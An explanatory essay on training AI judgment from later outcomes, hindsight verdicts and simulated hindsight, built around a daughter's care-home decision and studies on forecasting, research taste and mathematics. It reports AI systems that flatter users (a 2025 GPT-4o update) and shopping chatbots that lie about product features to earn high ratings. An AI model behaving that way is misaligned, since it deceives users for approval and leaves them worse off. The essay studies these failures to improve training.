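# Training AI evaluative judgment on delayed outcomes and hindsight

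## The difference between immediate approval, later outcomes and hindsight verdicts

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on ratings. A person scores an answer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. The rater usually scores the answer before anyone has acted on it. That hardly matters for a question about the capital of Peru, but a rater scoring advice about a debt or a sick parent is partly guessing how things will turn out. Some researchers have therefore proposed training models on what happens afterwards, or on the opinion of someone who has seen the outcome or read a plausible invented account of it.

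These proposals are easiest to assess for predictions, because we eventually learn whether a prediction came true, and harder to assess for evaluative judgments (that something is good, bad, right, wrong or worth doing).

### How ratings train a language model

A language model starts out as a program that continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large untuned model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. A model with further training gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

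The first chat assistants got much of that further training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the contractors would prefer. Finally, the original model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the original model to raise the scores.

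A reward model reduces each answer to one number. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores gives the chance that a rater would pick one answer over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%.

That number is the reward signal, the quantity the model is trained to increase. It does not include the rater's reasons, so if one contractor likes an answer because it is accurate and another because it is warm, both preferences raise the score in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured "human values". Lambert adds that the preferred answer in a comparison need not be correct, since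 the rater only has to prefer it to the other answers shown.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers reward correctness directly. Ratings remain useful where no such check exists, as in Lambert's example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most personal advice can't be checked by a program either. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that RLHF assumes people have stable preferences and can apply them immediately. That assumption looks weakest when the consequences come late.

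OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which immediate ratings probably did some harm. The company combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT‑4o that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update included other changes, so the case does not isolate the effect of the clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal and that user feedback had likely made matters worse. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

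### A daughter, a promise and a care home

A woman whose father has dementia might ask an AI assistant whether she should move him into a care home. She is exhausted, but she once promised him that she would never put him in one.

In *Entangled in uncertainty*, van Wijngaarden, van der Wedden and colleagues (2018) analyzed interviews with 47 Dutch family carers. Some had made such promises around the time of the diagnosis to reassure the person who was ill, and the promises later led them to put off the move until the last moment. *Self-Help Groups within Nursing Homes* reports the case of Regina, an Italian woman who had told her mother "I'll never let you go to a nursing home" but placed her in one when her mother was paralyzed and she herself had several hernias. Regina cried for a year and traced her guilt to the promise. Families also have other considerations. In *How people with dementia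 and their families decide about moving*, Lord, Livingston and colleagues (2016) interviewed 20 people with dementia or family carers around the time of the decision. The interviewees weighed a familiar home and the family's wishes against physical risk and the health of both carer and patient. The person with dementia often resented having so little say.

Suppose the assistant tells the daughter that she should move him. It says that he will be safer, that she will be able to sleep again, and that a promise she made before anyone knew how the illness would go is not one she must keep whatever the consequences. The claims about safety and sleep are predictions, while the claim about the promise and the recommendation to move him are evaluative judgments. A developer could score this reply with any of four signals.

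| Signal | What it is | What it would record here | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | A rating that someone gives on reading the answer, before its consequences are known | A thumbs-up, perhaps because the reply is kind and eases her guilt | Within a minute |
| Delayed outcome | A fact about the world, observed later, that scores the earlier answer | Whether her father has had a fall; whether he still lives in the home; her score on a depression questionnaire | Six months or a year after the move |
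| Hindsight verdict | An evaluator's judgment of the earlier answer after seeing what followed | Her opinion, having lived through it, of whether the advice was good | Whenever someone asks her, say five months later |
| Simulated hindsight | The same kind of judgment, made on consequences that a model has generated | Her opinion, or a paid rater's, after reading an invented account of the next six months | Within minutes |

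Waiting months for outcomes and hindsight verdicts is realistic. *Clinically significant changes in burden and depression among dementia caregivers* (Gaugler, Mittelman and colleagues, 2010) used data on carers' strain and depression from 6 and 12 months after a relative's admission to a nursing home. *Time to move?* analysed data from carers of cognitively impaired older people, whose regret about a housing decision was measured an average of 143 days after they made it.

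A delayed outcome is a fact about what happened after the advice, and it includes no judgment of that advice. "He fell twice before March" is true or false whatever anyone thinks of care homes. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that uses outcomes of this kind. A model states the probability that an event will happen. Afterwards, a separate language model with access to later news determines whether it did, without seeing the forecast. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the first model gave to what actually happened. If the assistant had given a 70% chance that the father would still be living in the care home after six months, it would score about −0.36 if he was there and −1.20 if he was not, regardless of whether living there was good for him.

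But the daughter asked whether she should move him, and a forecast alone can't answer that. Before anyone can score "you should move him" by the number of falls, somebody has to decide that falls matter, how much they matter compared with the evenings he spends asking to go home, and whether the broken promise counts. Those decisions set a standard of evaluation, the values or principles by which an outcome counts as good or bad. A developer who uses falls as the reward has chosen a standard in advance for every family that asks.

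In a hindsight verdict, the evaluator sets the standard. In *Time to move?*, 57.8% of carers reported no regret, 27.0% mild regret and 15.2% moderate to high regret. Two carers whose parents fared equally well could report different levels of regret, because regret depends on what a person thinks she owed as well as on what happened. It may also depend on when someone asks. *Mind the gap*, a systematic review of moves between care settings, found that carers described a sense of failure and lasting grief after the move, while some reported relief and safety as time went on.

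Simulated hindsight also involves a judgment, and the outcomes it is based on are a model's guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method. A world model, which generates the likely consequences of an action, describes what happens after the user acts on the advice, and an evaluator rates the advice in light of that account. In the main experiments, one language model both generated the consequences and stood in for the human evaluator.

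### Three ways a label can be wrong

Suppose the daughter's thumbs-up goes into the training data, but the advice did not deserve it. She may have made a mistaken prediction, expecting her father to settle within a fortnight when he never did. Carers make mistaken predictions in both directions. One woman in the study by van Wijngaarden and colleagues had reassured her husband that she would always look after him, as long as she could, and later realized she had had no idea what she was taking on.

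Hindsight is a remedy for this sort of error, and the definitions that Liang and colleagues give show why. They write U for the user's utility, a sum of how good each later moment is for her, with distant moments counting for less. How good a moment is depends on her preferences, which they call θ. They then define two quantities:

- foresight value = the average of U(θ) over what the person believes about the world after reading the answer
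- hindsight value = the average of U(θ) over what the world model implies about the world

The claimed advantage of hindsight is that a developer can withhold the answer from the world model, whereas a persuasive answer can distort the person's beliefs. But both quantities use the same preferences θ, so if the daughter gives her promise no weight, it has no weight in either.

A label can also be wrong because the standard behind it is mistaken. If she had foreseen everything correctly, including her father's distress, but approved of the advice because she counted only her own relief, showing her the following six months would confirm her forecasts without correcting her standard. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, distinguishes whether something satisfies a preference from whether it is good, and points out that whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles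 because of their race or gender. He also notes that an act may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" does not mean "keeps a promise", and keeping one is sometimes wrong. We could not tell which kind of case this was from a record of how the father fared.

Credit or blame can also go to the wrong decision. Suppose the father breaks a hip in his second month in the care home. He might have broken it even if he had stayed in his own home. The care home may have had too few staff at night, and the daughter may have chosen it over a better one because it was nearer. Giving the assistant a low mark for advising the move would then penalize it for someone else's choice or for bad luck.

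Engineers face the same difficulty when they train AI agents on long tasks, where they have to divide credit for one final result among dozens of actions. *RELACE* (2026) presents a technique in which the same model scores each action twice, once given the history up to that point and once given the final result as well. The change in score helps estimate how much credit the action deserves. Researchers also call this "hindsight", although no evaluator gives a verdict.

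An evaluator may credit an action very differently depending on how much it sees of what happened afterward. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had AI judges rank an agent's possible actions, then showed the judges what came next. Seeing only an action's immediate result moved that action almost two places in the ranking on average. In a household task that involved heating a mug, the immediate result misled one judge, whose score for opening the microwave dropped to 0.18. The score rose to 0.66 once the judge saw the mug being heated, and to 0.76 once it saw the whole record.

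There is less reason to expect hindsight to help in the daughter's case. The household task had a fixed goal, and the full record showed that the microwave had to be open before the mug could go in. No record shows what would have happened to the daughter's father if he had stayed at home. Hindsight directly addresses mistaken predictions, but it is much less able to correct a mistaken standard, and it can make misplaced blame worse by putting a vivid bad result in front of the evaluator. It might still help indirectly, since a woman who watches her father grieve may come to think differently about promises. The case for training moral judgment on hindsight depends on whether such changes of mind are common, whether they are improvements, and how much of the error in moral labels comes from bad prediction, all of which are open questions.

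### What "ground truth" means for a moral question

Calling the daughter's standard mistaken assumes that there is a fact it gets wrong. In machine learning, ground truth is the correct answer that a label is supposed to record, whether or not anyone can observe it. The idea is straightforward for a question like "will he still be there in six months?", but philosophers have long disputed whether a question like "would it be wrong to break the promise?" has a correct answer of this kind.

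Moral realists hold that moral claims are meant to report facts and that some of them do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) opens with the example that the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his word purports to report a fact, just as the claim that Nyx is a black cat does. Stronger versions of realism hold that moral facts don't depend on what people think, so the daughter, her father and every contractor could agree about the promise and all be wrong. A hindsight verdict is then testimony about a moral fact, and it may be well or poorly informed. Realists disagree about how far better information would help. Some think that most moral disagreement comes from disagreement about non-moral facts, which would make mistaken predictions the main problem. Others think that some moral disagreement would remain even if people agreed on those facts.

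Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides them into three camps. Noncognitivists think that people making moral judgments are not trying to state truths, and error theorists think that they are trying but always fail. On either view, there is no true moral answer for a label to record. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think they depend on us. A diamond consists of carbon whatever people think, but whether it is worth $1,000 depends on what people would pay for it. If the rightness of the move depends on attitudes in a similar way, a label is correct when it matches the right attitudes, and someone has to specify whose attitudes count and when. If the attitudes that counted were the daughter's own once she knew how the move went, her hindsight verdict would be close to the ground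 truth.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) concludes that if moral realism is false, nobody can benchmark a model's ethics, because there is nothing to check its answers against. This follows if realism is defined broadly, as it is in the paper, as the view that moral properties exist. Rejecting only mind-independent moral facts would not be enough to reach that conclusion, since the price of a diamond depends on people's minds and one can still be right or wrong about it.

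Whichever of these views is right, developers in practice have no correct answers to check against. *Position* (2026) finds no broadly applicable ground-truth data for normative ethics, the study of what people ought to do, and notes that each benchmark builds its own set of moral norms. Turtel and colleagues could test their forecasts against events, but a developer who wants to know whether the daughter's verdict after five months is closer to the moral truth than her thumbs-up can only compare that verdict with other people's judgments.

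## Training on real outcomes that arrive later

Researchers have taken outcome-based training furthest in forecasting, where models learn from questions such as how hot Dallas will be tomorrow. Others have come closer to evaluative judgment by using later events to train or test how well models judge which research is worth doing. Scoring a choice of research requires a standard of success as well as a record of what happened, as with the daughter's question about the care home.

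### Forecasting from old news

Turtel and colleagues avoided the wait by using events that were already over and hiding the results from the model. They collected dated English news articles up to a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about events due to be decided after it. The model being trained, called the predictor, is given only information from before the cutoff. A separate model, called the resolver, uses later news to answer the questions. The resolver is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stays fixed during training. The researchers discarded any question it could not answer with high confidence.

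The researchers used only events whose results came after the predictor's original training data ended, because hiding the articles would achieve little if that data already included the results. The training forecasts are dated from July 2024 to January 2025, and all the test questions are from February 2025 or later.

The logarithmic reward for each forecast can be written as one formula:

reward = y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

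Here p is the model's probability for the event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so one of the two terms is always zero. A forecast of 0.8 earns about −0.22 if the event happened and −1.61 if it did not. A more confident mistake earns a much lower reward, such as −4.61 for a forecast of 0.99 when the event does not happen. The researchers kept p between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible reward is about −6.9.

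This formula is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average reward by reporting the probability its evidence supports. Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. A model that always answers 70% gets an average reward of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for answering 50% and −0.76 for answering 90%. Many reasonable-looking rewards lack this property. For example, a developer could set the reward to p when the event happened and 1 − p when it did not. Answering 70% would then get 0.58 on average and answering 100% would get 0.70, so the model would learn to report certainty.

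For each question, the predictor produces four separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. Training then strengthens the chains that scored above the average of the four. If the probabilities were 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 and the event happened, the rewards would be −0.22, −0.51, −0.69 and −1.20, with an average of −0.66. The reasoning behind 0.8 and 0.6 would become more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody checks the reasoning, so a bad argument that ends in 0.8 gets the same boost as a good one. With a single event, whether good reasoning gets the boost is largely luck, so the method relies on thousands of events.

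Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the result, fell from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). The untrained model was barely better than answering 50% to every question, which would score 0.25. Training also reduced its calibration error, which measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies, from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model beat a related model with seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211 on the Brier measure. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its Brier score only slightly, to 0.239.

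All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generates this kind of training data, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. They have released the data and the trained model, so others can check the result. The evidence covers forecasts of public events with yes-or-no outcomes, made at most several weeks ahead.

They are a little too relaxed about the resolver's mistakes. They argue that such mistakes add noise but give the predictor nothing to exploit, because the resolver never sees the forecasts. That is right for random mistakes. But a resolver that consistently read ambiguous reports as "no" would train the predictor to give low probabilities to events that tend to be reported ambiguously. This probably matters little for elections, where the reports are clear.

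### Questions that resolve tomorrow

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events that had not happened yet, so there were no answers to hide. The system collects about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500. At 20:00, the model searches the web and gives a probability for each event. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and uses them to update the model. Training also covers the model's choice of searches, whereas in the Turtel experiment the researchers supplied the predictor's information.

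The reward is the negative squared error, −(p − y)². A forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. This is a proper scoring rule too, but its penalty for a confident mistake cannot exceed 1.

The researchers trained three small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They saved a copy of each model every day and later tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from day to day. The models also improved on questions in other formats, such as predicting the price of pork, and in some cases outscored GPT-5.4 with web search. Some of their skill may come from finding other people's forecasts, since the models could consult prediction markets. Han and colleagues leave open how large this effect is.

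Over five days, an average of about 36% of the questions had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Some websites published results late, and some events could be postponed or cancelled. The researchers discarded these questions. They say this wastes computation and loses training signal, but it can also bias a model if the missing answers differ from the rest.

Suppose 100 bills are due for a vote tomorrow. Sixty will pass on schedule, 20 will be voted down, and 20 will be postponed. The parliament's website reports votes the same evening but lists postponements only days later, so a system that keeps only the outcomes available that evening records 60 successes and 20 failures. A model trained on this sample gets the best reward by giving each bill a 75% chance of passing on schedule, although the true figure is 60%. This happens even with a proper scoring rule, because the rule encourages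 honest probabilities only for the questions that are scored.

A test can easily miss this error. Han and colleagues' daily benchmark also leaves out questions without a confirmed answer, although it waits two days for answers instead of one. Checking again after a week or a month would recover more of these questions, and Han and colleagues suggest finding better ways to use late answers.

### The case for learning from consequences

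Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They call a rating made without seeing the consequences "human prejudgement" and think it limits what a system can learn. A rater can reward only the strategies she recognizes as good, so if the system finds a better one that she doesn't appreciate, she will mark it down.

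Their examples of success come from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof-checking program. AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. In both cases fixed rules define success, since the checker either accepts or rejects a proof and the rules of the game determine who has won.

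Silver and Sutton want to extend this to ordinary life through "grounded rewards", which are signals from the environment. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and an agent working on climate change from carbon dioxide measurements. Silver and Sutton also include reports from people who have experienced the consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good. That is closer to a hindsight verdict than to a delayed outcome in the sense used here, because the eater is judging the cake.

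No single measurement captures everything a person wants, so Silver and Sutton propose combining several. For example, if a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into one number, which the assistant would try to increase. She would occasionally report how satisfied she was, and the system would use her reports to adjust how the network combines the measurements. A few human ratings could then guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

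The scheme still needs somebody's values, because the measurements supply the facts and the user's satisfaction determines how much each fact is worth. That seems fine for fitness or cake, where the user is about the best authority. The daughter is a good authority on whether she sleeps better after the move, but a much weaker one on whether she has wronged her father, and his dementia may prevent him from telling anyone.

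Silver and Sutton also argue that an AI trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things, and that people got past such ideas by testing them against the world. But those tests worked because the ideas led to predictions that failed. It is less obvious what observation would expose a mistaken view about promises. They expect that people could often correct a bad reward function by trial and error, though they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Such a correction requires someone to notice a result and already regard it as bad.

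### Citations, experiments and research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean skill at judging which questions are worth asking. This skill is the closest thing to evaluative judgment that anyone has trained on delayed outcomes at a large scale. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the label. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, each matching two papers from the same field and period, one of which had many more citations. A model called Scientific Judge read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one. It received 1 point for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

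In the tests, the model had to pick the right paper twice, with the order reversed the second time. A 30-billion-parameter version improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. On papers from 2025, which came out after the training period, it improved from 71.7% to 83.1%.

Training on citations also made the model better at picking the paper that peer reviewers had scored higher at a machine-learning conference (from 76.8% to 88.5%) and the one that had attracted more attention online (from 78.1% to 86.3%). Most of the gain remained when both papers came from the same faculty member's record or covered similar topics, so the model is less likely to have merely learned to recognize prestigious groups and popular subjects.

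The model became good at the factual task it was given, predicting which paper had the higher citation count. Tong and colleagues had made the evaluative judgment earlier, when they defined a paper's potential impact as the citations it can be expected to collect over time. They defend this definition by describing citations as a community's verdict and appealing to the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

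Citation counts reflect some hindsight, because an author who cites a paper has usually had a chance to see how its ideas held up. But authors also cite papers to criticize them or because everyone else in the field does, and a count doesn't distinguish between these reasons. A paper that the field recognizes only after 20 years will also look like a failure in the training data. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that problem and suggest modeling how citations build up over time.

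They also used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. Scientific Thinker read a paper and wrote several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's share of wins became its reward. After training, three other language models voted on whether the 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker or the same model before this training had the better idea, and the trained model won 81.5% of the time.

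Much of that improvement did not depend on citations, however. When the researchers used the same small judge without its citation training, the win rate was still 73.0%. Although the method began with years of citations, its final test was immediate approval from language models, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores choices of experiments by what the experiments achieve. It is a test, but a developer could turn its scores into training rewards. Its eight AI research tasks cover topics such as selecting training data and modeling human preferences. The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate AI system writes and runs the code, and the model reads the results before designing the next experiment. The model has 40 hours on one graphics processor to get the best score it can on data it never sees. Twenty-four human experts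 did the same job under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task serves as the comparison.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, meaning that it needed less than half as much computing time to reach a comparable score. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The scores depend on how well the resulting system performs, so nobody's opinion of the experiments affects them. An AI system classified 540 of the models' submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions.

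The paper still had to define good taste, and it chose efficiency. By that measure, the best models have been doubling their score every three months since December 2025. The paper also measured the quality of the final results regardless of computing time. By that measure, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both figures come from the same experiments, so the estimate of how fast AI taste is improving depends on which measure is used.

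TasteVal also gives the model a clear goal. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule, so the model had to guess what counted as a good result. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times. The experts had been given the rule, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. But it fits the suspicion that having a scoring rule is a large part of what makes these tasks manageable. Jaffe and Sherburn say they do not measure skill at picking problems worth solving, which is the most evaluative part of taste.

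For that part, researchers can still ask experts directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs, on which humans agree an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. The experts made these labels carefully, but the labels are still opinions about research that nobody has done yet.

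### Usefulness and reputation in mathematics

Usefulness is easier to distinguish from reputation in mathematics. Mathematicians can write definitions and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a program checks every step and records which earlier definitions and results each proof uses. Anyone can use this record to confirm that, for example, hundreds of later proofs rely on a new concept. The concept's reputation is reflected in whether mathematicians name it, list it among their main achievements, or cite the paper that introduced it.

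Contributors to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, list the main theorems and definitions in each file. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tried to predict which ones they would list. Some predictions used only what was visible at the start, such as the length of the statement, while others used how often later proofs relied on the item. The percentages below give the chance that a method ranks a listed item above an unlisted one, so guessing would score 50%.

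| What contributors listed | Features visible at the start | Later use in proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Main theorems | 78.3% | 58.1% |
| Main definitions | 60.9% | 67.7% |

Later use was a better guide than the features visible at the start for definitions, but adding it to those features made no difference for theorems. Gangloff concludes that "only the value of definitions needs hindsight". This makes sense, because we learn something from a theorem as soon as someone proves it, whereas people introduce a definition largely for what they can do with it later. A developer training a model's mathematical taste might therefore gain a lot by waiting to see how definitions are used, but almost nothing by doing the same for theorems.

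The comparison also shows that use and reputation differ. Even for definitions, later use puts about a third of the pairs in the wrong order. In research papers, Gangloff could rank a cited result above an uncited one from the same paper 62.5% of the time using only the kind of result and whether the authors had stated it in their introduction. Authors may be good judges of their own work, or readers may cite what they see in the introduction. In the second case, citations partly reflect the authors' initial judgment.

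A count of uses is objective but a poor measure of importance. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) maps 8.4 million dependencies among 308,129 entries in the library. The second most used entry, with 69,580 uses, is the rule that everything is equal to itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a famous result about division with remainders, is not in the top 100. Lean inserts about three quarters of the dependencies automatically. A model trained to maximize raw use would be rewarded for producing trivial rules. To measure usefulness better, someone would have to decide which later proofs matter and how much harder they would be without the concept.

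Designers of AI systems for mathematics have used both kinds of signal. *DreamProver* (2026) describes a system that builds a library of lemmas, small results that help to prove larger ones. When the library is full, the system removes the lemmas it has used least. The standard is simply whether a lemma helps with the system's current proofs.

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, instead rewarded a system for arriving at concepts from a list of well-known ones, in areas such as elementary number theory. The list makes success easy to check, but it covers only what mathematicians already value. A new concept earns no reward, however useful it might turn out to be. Silver and Sutton hope to remove this kind of limit.

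### A resolver for the care-home question

Suppose a developer wanted to train the daughter's assistant the way Turtel and colleagues trained their predictor. The question "Will her father be living in the care home in six months?" seems simple to resolve. The resolver would need rules for what to answer if he is in the hospital that week, has moved to a different home or has died, but the developer can write them in advance.

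Finding out what happened would be harder. The resolver in the Turtel experiment read the news, but newspapers don't report whether a particular man has settled into a care home. Somebody would have to ask the family or the staff, and some families would not reply. If families were less willing to answer when the move had gone badly, discarding the missing cases would make moving look better than it is, just as discarding the postponed votes made bills look more likely to pass.

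The assistant could also forecast how distressed the father would be if he moved and how distressed he would be if he stayed. The daughter can choose only one option, so only one of the forecasts will ever be scored.

The examples so far concern prediction. Judging advice also requires deciding how much each outcome matters. Suppose the developer asks the resolver whether moving the father was good advice. Six months later, he has had fewer falls and his daughter is sleeping again, but most evenings he asks to go home. Someone might score these changes as +2 for his safety, +3 for her health and −4 for his contentment. With equal weights the total is +1, and training would make the advice more likely in future. If his contentment counts double, the same facts total −3, and training would make the advice less likely. A developer who could not wait six months might have a model generate the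 facts instead, but would still need the weights.

The sum also leaves out the promise. The developer could add a penalty for breaking it, but would have to choose its size, and leaving the penalty out is the same as setting it to zero. The sum also depends on when the developer stops counting outcomes. A resolver's report after one month might include only the father's distress, while a report after two years might include the friends he had made there, or his death.

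A language model that made all these choices would be acting as an evaluator, and its answer would be a hindsight verdict. It would apply the standard it learned in its own training, which may come partly from the kind of immediate ratings the developer was trying to replace. Its mistakes would also be systematic. If it tended to give promises too little weight, it would do so for every family, and the assistant would learn to do the same.

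A developer could instead use delayed outcomes to train only the assistant's predictions about falls, sleep and homesickness, and have the assistant let the daughter weigh them. The forecasting experiments give some reason to expect better predictions, though they covered public events over days or weeks, not one family over half a year. If the training worked, the daughter might not have expected her father to settle within two weeks. But this training would not affect the assistant's claim that she was free to break her promise.

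## Training on simulated hindsight

When a family has just asked for advice, there is no outcome to learn from yet, but a model can quickly write a plausible account of the next six months. Liang and colleagues first described a method for training on such accounts, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), in January 2025 and published it in a conference volume in July 2026. It worked well on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. For the daughter's question, a model would have to simulate the consequences of the advice and often her reaction to them.

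### From conversation to rating

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. She asks a shop's chatbot about three televisions and decides which one to buy, if any. A world model then generates the result, for example that the television arrives and doesn't have 8K. She rates the chatbot, or says which of two chatbots served her better, only after seeing this result. In RLHF, she would have given her rating before the television arrived. The rest of the training is the same.

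Liang and colleagues define foresight and hindsight value in terms of the same utility U, which is a sum over the moments after the conversation:

U = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᴺ·r_N

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the values of successive moments, N is the number of simulated steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Her utility depends on the true state of the world, s (the television lacks 8K), and on her state of mind after the conversation, z (she is sure it has 8K). EU(s, z; θ) is the utility she can expect from that starting point, given her preferences θ. The two values are then

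- foresight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ) over s drawn from b(s | z), her own beliefs after the conversation
- hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z; θ) over s drawn from W(s), the world model's beliefs

The person's state of mind affects the foresight value through both her actions and the outcomes she expects from them, but it affects the hindsight value only through her actions.

### Why false hopes earn nothing

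Suppose no television in the shop has 8K. The customer gets +1 if she buys one with 8K, −1 if she buys one without it and 0 if she leaves. An honest chatbot tells her the shop has nothing suitable, so she leaves with 0. A dishonest chatbot makes her 95% sure that one of the televisions has 8K. Her foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90, so training on immediate approval rewards the lie. Her hindsight value, after she buys the television and learns that it lacks 8K, is −1, so training on hindsight rewards honesty.

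The world model's prompt must therefore exclude the conversation. If the prompt included the chatbot's claim, the world model might treat it as fact and simulate the delivery of an 8K television, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for lying.

Liang and colleagues add that the world model can make mistakes without giving the chatbot a reason to lie, since nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change those mistakes. This holds only if the mistakes are infrequent enough. Suppose the world model generates an 8K television 30% of the time, whatever the chatbot said. Getting the customer to buy then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is worse than honesty. But if it generates one 60% of the time, a purchase earns 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 on average, and training will favor whatever talk leads to a purchase, including lies.

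### The shopping experiments

The researchers built three settings, each with ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In every conversation, the user chose between three options, each with a price and eight features. Each feature could be present, absent or unspecified, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible profiles for each category. Only the chatbot could see the full table of features. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and kept another 1,200 examples for testing. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, made the decision and compared the chatbots.

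The researchers could use the table to calculate what they call true utility. A user who chose nothing scored 0, and one whose choice lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

The table below gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both columns use a scale from −1 to 1.

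| Training signal | User's satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight, larger model as world model | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, assistant's own model as world model | 0.49 | +0.12 |

Trained on immediate approval, the chatbot earned nearly perfect ratings but left customers much worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training it on simulated hindsight instead left them slightly better off than if they had bought nothing. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate approval also raised satisfaction and reduced true utility, while training on hindsight increased true utility.

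In these runs the customer had *partial hindsight*, meaning she learned only limited information, such as whether her purchase had the feature she needed. Liang and colleagues also tried *oracle hindsight*, which gave her all the information. They report a true utility of +0.24 with oracle hindsight, not much above the +0.18 with partial hindsight. They conclude that immediate ratings were flawed mainly because users made mistaken predictions, and less because information was hidden.

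Partial hindsight can still miss a false claim when the product meets the customer's needs. In one example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $950 and another for $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight falsely told her that the $950 machine was the only suitable one. She bought it, and it did have adjustable racks, so nothing in her hindsight would have exposed the false claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues more broadly that gaming a reward makes language models indifferent to truth, which leads to flattery, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Hindsight discourages these habits only when the evaluator sees evidence of them.

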